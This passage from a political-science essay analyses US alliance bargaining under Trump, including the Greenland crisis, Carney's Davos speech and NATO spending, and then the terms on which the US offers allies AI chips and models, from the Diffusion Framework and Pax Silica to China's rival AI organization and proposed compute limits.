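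Trump linked military protection to money more openly than earlier presidents had. In March 2025 he said he would not defend NATO allies that did not pay. In June, on his way to the summit in The Hague where members set a new spending target of 5 percent of GDP, he told reporters there were numerous definitions of Article 5. Spain refused to commit to the figure, and Trump said he would make it pay through trade. Walt thinks Trump gets too much credit for the higher defense budgets, because they were already rising and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had done at least as much to raise them.

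Institutions at home did provide some restraint. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of these tariffs did not authorize them. The same day, Trump announced a new global tariff under a different law.

### Greenland

In December 2024, Trump said that American ownership of Greenland was an "absolute necessity." Denmark responded in January 2025 by announcing 14.6 billion kroner, about $2 billion, for Arctic security. In October it added 27.4 billion kroner and ordered sixteen more American F-35 fighters. But Trump renewed his demand in early January 2026, after American forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said that an American attack on a NATO country would end everything, including the alliance.

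Several European governments sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland for exercises with Denmark. On January 17 Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on eight countries, including Denmark, Britain, France and Germany, to start on February 1 and rise to 25 percent in June unless they agreed to the sale of Greenland. European leaders discussed retaliating together, and the European Parliament suspended work on approving the previous summer's trade deal. American share prices fell about 2 percent on January 20. The next day, in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said he would not use force. Hours later, after meeting Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, he announced the outline of a deal on the Arctic and dropped the tariffs.

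We cannot tell which restraint worked, because investors, Congress, united European opposition and Rutte's diplomacy all pushed in the same direction that week. In *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, Tabatabai and Drennan (2026) judged by mid-February that the worst of the crisis seemed to have passed, but that continued coercion undermines the trust that makes allied commitments credible. Denmark's military intelligence service had warned in December that the United States no longer ruled out using force, "even against allies."

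Trump defended his demand for Greenland by arguing that countries defend what they own and "don't defend leases." Lake's theory of specific assets does not support him, because there was little Danish opportunism to guard against. Denmark had never threatened to close a base. The United States had itself reduced its presence in Greenland from thousands of personnel at the height of the Cold War to one base with about 150, and Danish leaders repeatedly said it could send more. By Tilly's test, protection from Russia is a genuine service to Denmark, but protection from an American seizure of Greenland would be a racket because the United States would be the source of the threat.

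### Carney's speech at Davos

In *Davos 2026*, a speech given on January 20, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) described the bargain from the side of a subordinate state. He said that American leadership had helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for settling disputes, and that Canada had joined the order's institutions, praised its principles and avoided pointing out that the strongest countries exempted themselves when convenient. "This bargain no longer works," he said, calling the change "a rupture, not a transition" and citing great powers' use of tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons.

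This is close to Lake's exchange of public goods for cooperation. Carney is a good witness because he was describing benefits his country had enjoyed while announcing that it would now rely on them less. But he was justifying his policy to allies and investors, so he had a reason to present the break as sharp.

Authority in Lake's sense requires subordinates to believe they ought to comply, and Carney's main image does not fit that. He took it from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, who described a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia putting a slogan in his shop window. The greengrocer does not believe the slogan but displays it to avoid trouble, and the system lasts because everyone else does the same. Carney said that Canada had also kept a sign in its window. If that is accurate, Canada's leaders found it useful to comply for decades with rules they privately thought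 partly false. Carney did call the old arrangement beneficial, which Havel never said of communism, so Carney's evidence supports Lake's claim that subordinates exchange compliance for benefits better than it supports the claim that they feel a duty to comply.

Carney warned that countries that negotiate alone with a much stronger state compete "to be the most accommodating," and he urged middle powers to act together, as the merchant towns had done. Canada's plan relied on finding other partners. He listed twelve trade and security agreements on four continents in six months, entry into the European Union's defense purchasing program, and a new partnership with China. He also said Canada's commitment to Article 5 was unwavering, so he was trying to reduce its dependence on the United States without leaving NATO.

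In *From transition to rupture*, the historian Adam Tooze called Carney's speech by far the weightiest reaction from any head of government, although Carney never mentioned Trump by name. Trump was unimpressed, Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*. On January 24 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Carney replied that Canada was not seeking a free trade agreement with Beijing.

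### Broken, renegotiated or exposed

Walt's account comes closest to describing a broken contract. He uses "predatory hegemony" for a strategy in which the leading state tries to gain more than its partner from every transaction, and would rather have a deal that harms its partner than one in which both gain but the partner gains more. All great powers treat rivals this way at times. Walt thinks the United States now treats allies this way too, whereas earlier governments put heavy pressure on them only occasionally, as Eisenhower did over Suez in 1956 and Nixon did over gold in 1971. He expects the policy to bring short-term concessions and then decline, because China gives other states an alternative.

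The administration describes its policy as a renegotiation. In a speech on April 7, 2025, Stephen Miran, then chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that the United States provides the world with a security umbrella and with reserve assets, the dollar and Treasury bonds, at great cost to American taxpayers and manufacturers. He said other countries could pay their share by accepting tariffs without retaliating, buying more American goods, spending more on defense, building factories in the United States, or sending money to the Treasury. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 likewise says that wealthy allies must take primary responsibility for their own regions. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson whom Walt quotes, said in August 2025 that "the results speak for themselves" and pointed to trade deals and promised investment.

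The contractual view allows a dominant state to ask for better terms when its costs exceed its gains, and some American complaints about allied budgets are as old as NATO. *International Legitimacy Lost?* treats Trump as a product of long-running changes, which suggests that another president would probably have sought some better terms too. Joe Biden's administration continued parts of Trump's approach. For example, it kept blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which Trump's first administration had left unable to hear cases.

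The administration weakened its case by not sticking to its terms. Six of the eight countries that Trump threatened over Greenland belonged to the European Union, which had agreed to his trade terms less than six months earlier. On January 26, 2026, he said he would raise South Korea's tariff from 15 percent to 25 percent because its legislature had not yet approved their deal. A subordinate that accepts worse terms wants to know that it will get something in return. Brookings similarly argues that the dollar's role has long depended on trust in American institutions and predictable economic management.

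Sophie Wushuang Yi, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that Washington has always dominated its allies and adversaries and has only become more honest about it. The 1954 coup in Guatemala and Carney's admission that the rules were partly false support her argument. The cases of France, New Zealand and the Philippines do not support it, because all three refused American demands and lost only what the United States had been supplying. Threats to take an ally's territory are different from anything Washington did to those three.

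American policy toward European politics gives her argument more support. The National Security Strategy refers to "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations." In February 2025, days before a German election, Vice President JD Vance met Alice Weidel, the leader of the far-right Alternative for Germany. This resembles Lake's indirect rule, but the partner was weaker than Adenauer, whom Dulles had backed in 1953. The party won about 21 percent of the vote and went into opposition.

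Robert Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, thinks American leadership is in retreat and that bluster hides this. That would fit the case in which a dominant state withdraws because the burden of providing order has come to outweigh its gain. He acknowledges that the bombing of Iran is hard to reconcile with this view.

These readings overlap, since a government can break one promise while renegotiating another, but they lead us to expect different things.

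| What to observe | Contract broken | Contract renegotiated | Domination exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms after an ally signs a deal | They change again | They hold for years | They change whenever Washington wants more |
| Protection for allies that pay | Remains doubtful | Becomes firmer | Depends on deference more than on payment |
| An ally turns to another supplier | Washington loses influence and largely accepts it | Washington improves its offer | Washington punishes the ally |
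| Allied compliance | Falls, with complaints about broken promises | Continues at the new price | Continues where leaving is dangerous and falls elsewhere |
| A later president restores the old terms | Allies return slowly and ask for firmer guarantees | There is little to restore | Allies treat the change as a matter of tone |

By mid-2026 the evidence was mixed. The tariff threats against Denmark and Canada fit domination, but Trump dropped the threat against Denmark, and Canada kept most of its new agreements. Allied behavior best fits a broken contract. The Carnegie Endowment finds long-standing allies imitating the "fence-sitting" of emerging powers, and Leslie Vinjamuri's *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism* describes how Europeans are still working to reduce their dependence on the United States over the long term. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle Powers Take Center Stage*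 cautions that international orders rarely collapse all at once.

Defense budgets are a useful indicator because the readings disagree about what the dominant state should want. A ruler who depends on submission should not want its subordinates to be able to defend themselves, so the American demand that allies spend 5 percent of GDP on defense looks more like renegotiation or retreat. But if allies spend the money on American weapons, they would become more dependent. The share of European orders that goes to American companies is therefore a better indicator than the total.

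Philip Gordon, who advised Vice President Kamala Harris on national security, argues in *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) that the United States depends on the old order and can restore it. Carney told his audience that it is not coming back. A new American president will take office in January 2029, but allies will know by then that one election can change the terms, and a friendly speech will not make them forget it. They may ask for commitments that are harder to reverse, or keep their new suppliers whatever Washington offers. Canada has set a target of doubling its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade.

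## What the United States has offered and demanded over AI

Allies deciding how far to rely on the United States also depend on it for advanced AI. American companies design most of the chips that train and run AI systems, and they develop most frontier models (the most capable available at a given time). Other countries therefore use this technology on terms that the American government can change. We can ask the same questions about those terms as about Micronesia's compact: what each side gives, whether the text binds anyone, who decides cases it doesn't cover, and how a partner can leave.

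### Chips by tier

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also covered chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which gave it a say over the factories in Taiwan that make most of them. The framework extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

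- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy almost freely.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which could buy up to a limit.
- Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy nothing.

A Tier 2 country could import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. The limit would rise to about 100,000 if its government signed an arrangement aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. A single company that met American security standards could install up to about 320,000 chips in two years. In an unusually explicit exchange between states, Washington offered a government permission to import about 50,000 more chips in return for some of its authority over what technology it sells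 and to whom.

American officials were mainly worried that chips would leak to China, and they sorted countries into tiers by how far they trusted them to prevent it, not by past loyalty. Panama, the most subordinate country in security on Lake's 1995 scores, was in Tier 2, along with several NATO members.

Many governments resented the ranking. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, India, Singapore and the UAE objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The framework also split the European Union's single market by placing ten member states in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2. The European Commission replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk."

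On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, complaining that it had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status." This pleased those countries' governments, but they had no formal part in issuing or rescinding it, and any that had planned to align their policies with the United States in exchange for chips lost that option.

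The same day, the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. After China protested, the department changed the wording to a warning about risk. The first version was closer to a command than anything in the framework, because in it the department told countries what they could do with a Chinese product on their own territory.

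### Packages for export

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, which proposed exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance." Trump signed an order that month creating an export program. Groups of companies propose packages that range from chips and data centers to applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support. The government can then help with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and diplomacy.

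The buyer gets a working system, often on easier credit, and commits itself to American suppliers for as long as the equipment lasts. It does not formally give up any right to make policy. But chips, models and applications that work together are expensive to replace one at a time, as air forces that buy American fighters have found, so the buyer's alternatives get worse after it signs.

American officials answer that integration gives countries more control over their future than trying to build everything themselves. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) rejects global governance of AI and presents American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty." This argument is partly persuasive, since a mid-sized country that insisted on domestic chips and models would probably get worse ones, later and at greater expense. But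 a country that owns a data center still depends on Washington for licenses to expand it.

Foreign companies have found it hard to take part. At the same summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, announced a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American system. The Atlantic Council found no mention of the initiative in the Commerce Department's March guidance, and foreign firms appeared ineligible for the export groups.

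The UAE negotiated something closer to a bargain between governments. In May 2025 the two countries announced a campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. The White House said that the UAE would pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and would align its national security rules more closely with American ones. The United States kept control over chip deliveries. The Commerce Department did not approve a large sale directly to G42, the Emirati AI company behind the campus, until November 2025, and it limited that sale to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

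### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department brought allies to Washington to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, which covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. The founders included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

The full text, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, uses weak language for both what is offered and what is demanded. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. They also intend to coordinate the enforcement of "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern," and seek to use only data networks that such countries do not control.

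The word "respective" leaves each government in charge of its own export controls and investment rules. The signatories did not name China, define a country of concern, create a body to interpret the text or set out a procedure for leaving. The Micronesian compact lets Washington decide unforeseen security questions after consultation, but Pax Silica gives no government that right on paper. In practice, each government therefore decides for itself, and the United States decides what it will sell.

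At least one important country, the Netherlands, hesitated. It is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. It attended the December summit, and some early reports listed it as a signatory, but the Atlantic Council found that it had chosen not to sign despite repeated American requests. It had already made a substantial concession by restricting ASML's sales to China in coordination with Washington, whereas signing would have been symbolic.

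The Pax Silica declaration was more attractive to countries worried about China. *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة*, a column in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, cites International Energy Agency figures that in 2024 China refined 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets. When India signed in February 2026, Helberg said the signatories were rejecting dependence used as a weapon (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

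By Tilly's test this is mostly genuine protection, because the United States did not create China's dominance in minerals. But it did contribute to the immediate danger, since China restricted mineral exports partly in retaliation for American tariffs.

Nine parties, including Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at a second summit on June 25, 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). About two dozen governments had signed by then, though published totals differ slightly.

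In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said it signed because it expected stronger supply chains, better coordination with allies and new business for European companies. It also presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and linked it to a package of laws, adopted shortly before, that includes a second Chips Act. So the EU was joining the American arrangement while paying to improve its alternatives to it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* is less confident, and argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

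Thirty-five governments also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the June summit. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) says it covers regulation that favors innovation, research on energy and minerals, wider access to computing power and possible joint exports of AI systems. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

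If the statement were binding, this would be a large concession, because a government would be giving up decisions about its own citizens' safety. But *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that, by the State Department's description, the signatories agreed only symbolically to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision." Changes in European law are also weak evidence of obedience. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months that summer, but that the act's transparency rules took effect on August 2. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

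The promised benefits have been slow to arrive. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but finds few tangible results. The most notable are a training program with Stanford University and a pilot project to track cargo through Panama. He warns that partners will lose interest if they do not see clear benefits. Members do get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but this helps them as customers and hardly amounts to order in Lake's sense.

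Real-time tracking in the Panama project would speed up customs and, as Bean notes, help officials enforce export controls. The United States would use the same equipment to provide a service to its partners and to monitor them, which would lower its governance costs. Bean gives the request to Congress as $50 billion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts it at $50 million, a far more plausible sum for a pilot, alongside a proposed fund of $250 million. Together these would be less than a tenth of what Micronesia receives under its compact, and their financing was still uncertain in early December.

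### Eighteen days offline

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to block foreigners from its Fable and Mythos models. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, which cut off Americans as well. They were still offline on June 25, when the new members of Pax Silica signed in Washington. The models returned after the government lifted the controls.

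The order was addressed to a company and required nothing of foreign governments. Foreign users lost access because an American supplier obeyed American law. This resembles Panama's dependence on the Federal Reserve. The United States had promised the Pax Silica signatories that it would "endeavor" to provide access, but that promise gave them no right to notice, consultation or compensation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, emphasizes that a supplier can revoke access to a model and that the user cannot stockpile it. Oil can be stockpiled, and most members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, enough to cover an 18-day interruption several times over. A country with its own data center can keep using the chips it has already received, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet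 loses it when the supplier ends access.

The direct loss from such an interruption can be small. Suppose the order worth 12 a year in the earlier example consists entirely of access to a model. Losing 18 days of access in a year removes about 0.6, so after giving up the 5 that the United States demands, the partner gets 11.4 − 5 = 6.4, still more than its outside option of 4. But a cautious partner will now prepare for the next interruption. If keeping a rival's model ready costs 1 a year and raises the outside option to 6, the partner gets 12 − 1 − 5 = 6 inside the arrangement and 6 outside it. It then has no reason to prefer the American offer, and would leave if the United States demanded any more.

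Both models were new in June, so few foreign organizations can have depended on them heavily. The same order would do far more damage to hospitals or banks that had spent several years building their systems around a model.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes on how countries without frontier models should deal with those that have them, favors mutual dependence, in which a partner supplies something the United States would miss. South Korea makes most of the specialized memory that advanced AI chips need, the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines are irreplaceable for now, and the UAE has energy and capital. Leicht's approach is more realistic for these countries than for most of the 35 signatories, but even they would find it hard to use their leverage quickly. Halting sales of ASML machines would hurt American chip production over months and years, while Washington can cut off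 a model in a day.

Anthropic restricted access before the government did. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about fifty organizations, which would use it to repair important software and share what they learned. The launch partners it named were American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

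Foreign countries still benefited, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers in Warsaw and Nairobi get the repair too. Lake describes this kind of spillover, but it does not extend to software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or power grid controls. For that software, the country's government would need its own access, and a private company with no obligation to any foreign state would decide whether to grant it.

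### The August letter

China launched its own organization for AI cooperation in July 2026, and Kazakhstan became a founding member three weeks after signing Pax Silica. Reuters reported on August 14 (in a story The Jerusalem Post also published, as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*) that the State Department had drafted a response addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They called signing Pax Silica "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment," and said a country could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own."

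An American official, speaking to Reuters and quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, argued that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing one. If a member learned how its partners protect their chips and minerals and also worked closely with Beijing, the others would have reason to worry. The argument's weakness is that the June signatories had received no secrets and had agreed only to a shared vision.

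In Lake's terms, the State Department was asking for a sphere of influence over AI, like the American one in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine. The declaration that governments had signed contained no request for exclusivity. Washington was now interpreting an unwritten term on its own, as a dominant state with residual rights of control would.

The United States weakened its own case for exclusivity. Four days before the December summit, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips, which are powerful but not its newest, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Partners could reasonably ask why they should avoid a Chinese organization while Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. South Korea, a founding member, had another reason for doubt six weeks after the signing, when Trump threatened it with a higher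 tariff.

Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. If the department did send it, the letter had no visible effect on Kazakhstan by late October, when RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still counted the country among 25 signatories of Pax Silica and as the only one in both camps. Indonesia was also seeking benefits from both camps, and Singapore was considering joining the Chinese organization, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the newspaper, "We don't want this binary choice."

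On November 15 the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories called it "a shared endeavor" to protect technologies and infrastructure such as ports, data networks and the means of making chips. They proposed five working groups, on subjects from regulation to security. They did not include the August demand for exclusivity, and they left open who would decide whether a technology was sensitive.

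The partners also deferred to Trump on a small point in the text. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that he had ordered the American government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence." The partners accepted his term, with a footnote noting that some of them mean "artificial intelligence" by it.

Opinion about the San Francisco Declaration divided predictably. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an exclusive circle that politicizes and blockades the supply chain. Al Bayan saw an opening for the UAE, which has mining investments, ports around the world and the Abu Dhabi campus. It argued that the next stage would be negotiations over which technologies to protect and on what conditions, and that a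 country that helped run the supply chain could help write the rules. This is the fullest case for joining from a partner's side, but it depends on working groups that had yet to produce anything.

Some people in partner countries rejected the offer. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub of roughly 4,000 acres. The protests recall the Philippine Senate's 1991 vote against the US bases. In Lake's later theory, such a hub strengthens the local groups that profit from it and gives their opponents a foreign target to campaign against.

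### What China offers

On July 16, 2026, twenty-nine governments, including Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, Beijing describes the organization's purpose as international cooperation, global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. As an intergovernmental organization, it is more formal than Pax Silica, but its founders had not yet had time to show what membership would require.

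Members hope for Chinese investment and a voice in setting standards. The research group AidData, cited in The Korea Times, found that Chinese state bodies had provided grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. So far Beijing has not made members choose between China and the United States. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, three weeks after his AI minister signed the American declaration.

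China's other offer is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides, which answers Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern about revocable access. It still needs chips to run the model, and it loses access to improvements if the developer stops publishing them. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models, so the openness may not last. Beijing has also used its control of critical minerals as leverage in trade disputes. A country that switched from American models to Chinese ones would be relying on another supplier that has cut off access before.

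### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What it gives | Does it bind? | Who decides unforeseen cases | How a partner leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Framework, January to May 2025 | Advanced chips, up to a limit in Tier 2 | Security conditions; aligned export controls for a higher limit | It would have bound exporters and licensed buyers, but Washington could change it | Commerce Department | Stops buying; Washington withdrew it first |
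| Export program, from July 2025 | Complete AI systems, with American finance | Reliance on American suppliers | Commercial contracts do | Commerce Department for support and licenses; courts or arbitrators for contracts | Ends the contract and replaces the system |
| Deal with the UAE, May 2025 | Chips and a large campus | Investment in the United States; closer alignment of security rules | Partly, through licenses and contracts | Commerce Department, license by license | Loses future chips and keeps those delivered |
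| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | An effort to provide access; help with purchases and investment | Coordination on security and supply chains | No | Nobody on paper | Stops taking part |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing; foreigners lost access to two models | Nothing | It bound the company | American government | Uses another model |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model, for chosen organizations | Shared findings | Under the company's terms | Anthropic, within American law | Stops using the model |
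| Draft letter, August 2026 | Continued membership of Pax Silica | The right to join China's organization | No; it was a draft | State Department | Accepts exclusion |
| China's organization, from July 2026 | A voice in standards and the prospect of investment | Political support for China's approach | The founding agreement created a legal body | Members in form, with China the strongest | Withdraws; downloaded models keep working |

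The promises in these arrangements are weak, and the American government or an American company decides nearly every question that affects delivery. The partners have kept their formal freedom, and in most cases they can leave without breaking a rule.

### Authority, market power or coercion

Authority in Lake's sense requires commands that subordinates believe they ought to obey, and few of these arrangements contain commands to states. Buyers can accept the conditions a seller sets on a scarce product simply because they want the product. A Tier 2 government that considered aligning its export controls in return for chips was weighing a trade. Lake's contract also starts from an exchange, but the exchange has to produce a sense of obligation that outlasts any single purchase, and none of these arrangements had existed for even two years.

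The UAE comes closest to the contractual model. It receives something valuable, gives up some control over its security rules and has begun to anticipate what Washington wants, as Lake expects of subordinates where authority works well. Middle East AI News reports that in February 2026 G42 announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands. But G42 needs American licenses to expand, so its commercial interest is enough to explain the framework. Evidence that the UAE acts from duty would have to come from its compliance with a burdensome request that was not tied to chips.

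By the earlier test, a dominant state coerces a country when it pushes that country below what it would have if left alone. Excluding Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would not be coercion, because the country would lose only what the United States had been supplying. The June order also withdrew something the United States had been supplying, although a country that had given up its alternatives to adopt American models would have a stronger complaint. The original announcement about Huawei's chips came much nearer to coercion, since it threatened countries for using another supplier's product. American pressure on other suppliers to refuse those countries would also come much nearer to coercion.

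The August draft is the best evidence that some American officials were claiming authority and not just using market power. They wrote that countries had made a "commitment" by signing, which implies an obligation. That claim becomes authority only if partners accept it, and the ten governments that met in San Francisco left it out of their declaration. Kazakhstan rejected exclusivity in practice and had suffered no reported penalty by late October. Lake's theory allows a dominant state to discipline a member when the other members accept the rule it broke, but there was little sign that they accepted exclusivity.

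Singapore is a better test of the American demand for exclusivity than Kazakhstan, which Washington may tolerate because it wants the minerals. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, a few weeks after reports that it was considering joining the Chinese organization. If it joins and keeps its American access, the demand will have failed with one of Washington's closest technology partners in Asia. If it stays out, its ministers may have decided that membership was worth little, feared losing chips, or thought that a signatory of Pax Silica should not join. Only the last reason would mean that the United States had acquired authority.

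## What a contract around advanced AI would have to contain

Singapore could weigh the American and Chinese offers against each other in 2026 because both were worth something to it. It would have much less bargaining power if one state pulled so far ahead in AI that no rival offer was worth considering.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Situational Awareness* essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that someone will gain such a lead. Whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) would have billions of automated scientists, who could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq's army was the fourth largest in the world and roughly matched the coalition in men and tanks, but the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground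 war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or possibly even months, could be as decisive.

The Gulf War shows what a large gap in weapons does on a battlefield, but not that a lead in AI would open such a gap, because someone still has to test the new weapons and build them in quantity. Aschenbrenner concedes there would be frictions but expects robots to do much of the building. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) discuss what might follow once somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. One possibility they consider is "not much," because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

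No state had a decisive lead in advanced AI in 2026. ORF Middle East judged that Chinese open-weight models were already good enough for most business uses and cost far less than American ones. A decisive lead is still worth considering because it would give weaker states the greatest need for a contract and the leading state the least reason to offer one.

### What the leading state could supply

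Protection from AI-enabled attack is the closest equivalent to the security that Lake's dominant states provide. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist editorial in The Straits Times, explains why second-best models may not be enough. If an attacker has version 5 of a model, the defender has version 4, and version 5 finds even one flaw in the defender's software that version 4 missed, the attacker gets in. The leading state can therefore protect a partner only by giving it a model about as good as the attacker's.

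The editorial instead predicts a hierarchy of access. The United States would keep the best AI capabilities for itself, as it kept the F-22 fighter, and sell allies the next best, as it sold them the F-35. Everyone else would get a weakened version. This would make allies safer from third parties but leave them exposed to the United States. The protection would also come closer to Tilly's protection racket if hackers attacked those allies with a model that American companies had failed to secure.

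The leading state could also control dangerous AI systems, including its own. Other countries have a large stake in this, since a pathogen designed with an American model would spread to other countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the American government sees them before any other trusted partner. Foreign governments have to take the results on trust. A contract could entitle them to see the results or to send their own testers.

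Dependable access would require a promise about cutoffs like the one in June 2026. A share of the gains would matter most if AI took over much of the work people now do, because income would then move from wages, which governments everywhere tax, to the owners of models and chips, who are mostly in one or two countries.

### What the others could give

Other states could contribute things that the leading state needs, or cede rights over their own policy.

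| What a partner gives | Who could give it | Kind | Use to the leading state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on its own frontier development | Any state with large data centers | Right | Fewer places where a dangerous system could appear |
| Inspection of data centers | The same states | Right | Evidence that others respect the limits |
| Aligned export rules | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Right | Fewer routes by which rivals get chips and machines |
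| Chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan | Good | Production of advanced chips |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | Good | The chips themselves |
| Memory | South Korea | Good | A component of every advanced AI chip |
| Sites and energy | The Gulf states, Canada, Norway | Good | Data centers that it cannot power quickly at home |

A country that sells memory chips does not have to obey its buyers, but it accepts a command if it lets foreign inspectors into its data centers and stops a training run because they object. The Atlantic Council's list of what countries bring to Pax Silica consists almost entirely of goods, such as Australian minerals, British and Israeli chip design, and Swedish telecommunications equipment. A contract in Lake's sense would also have to give the dominant state some rights of command, such as the right to inspect data centers or stop training runs.

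States can agree to limit frontier development only if someone can measure it. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires permission for any training run that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP). If one of Nvidia's H100 chips sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, such a run would occupy about 80,000 of them for a year. A facility of that size draws as much electricity as a small city, so a government would find it hard to hide. But as training methods improve, developers will need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Somebody must therefore have the right to lower the threshold, and whoever has that right controls what every other member may build.

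### If the leading state no longer needs them

In the worked example, the dominant state gained 6 from compliance and gave up 3 to supply order and restrain itself. Suppose a decisive lead in AI cuts the gain to 2, because the state's automated factories now make what it used to import, while it still has to give up 3. It would lose 1 by continuing, so it stops. The subordinate's payoff then drops from 7 to its outside option of 4, even though it has obeyed every command.

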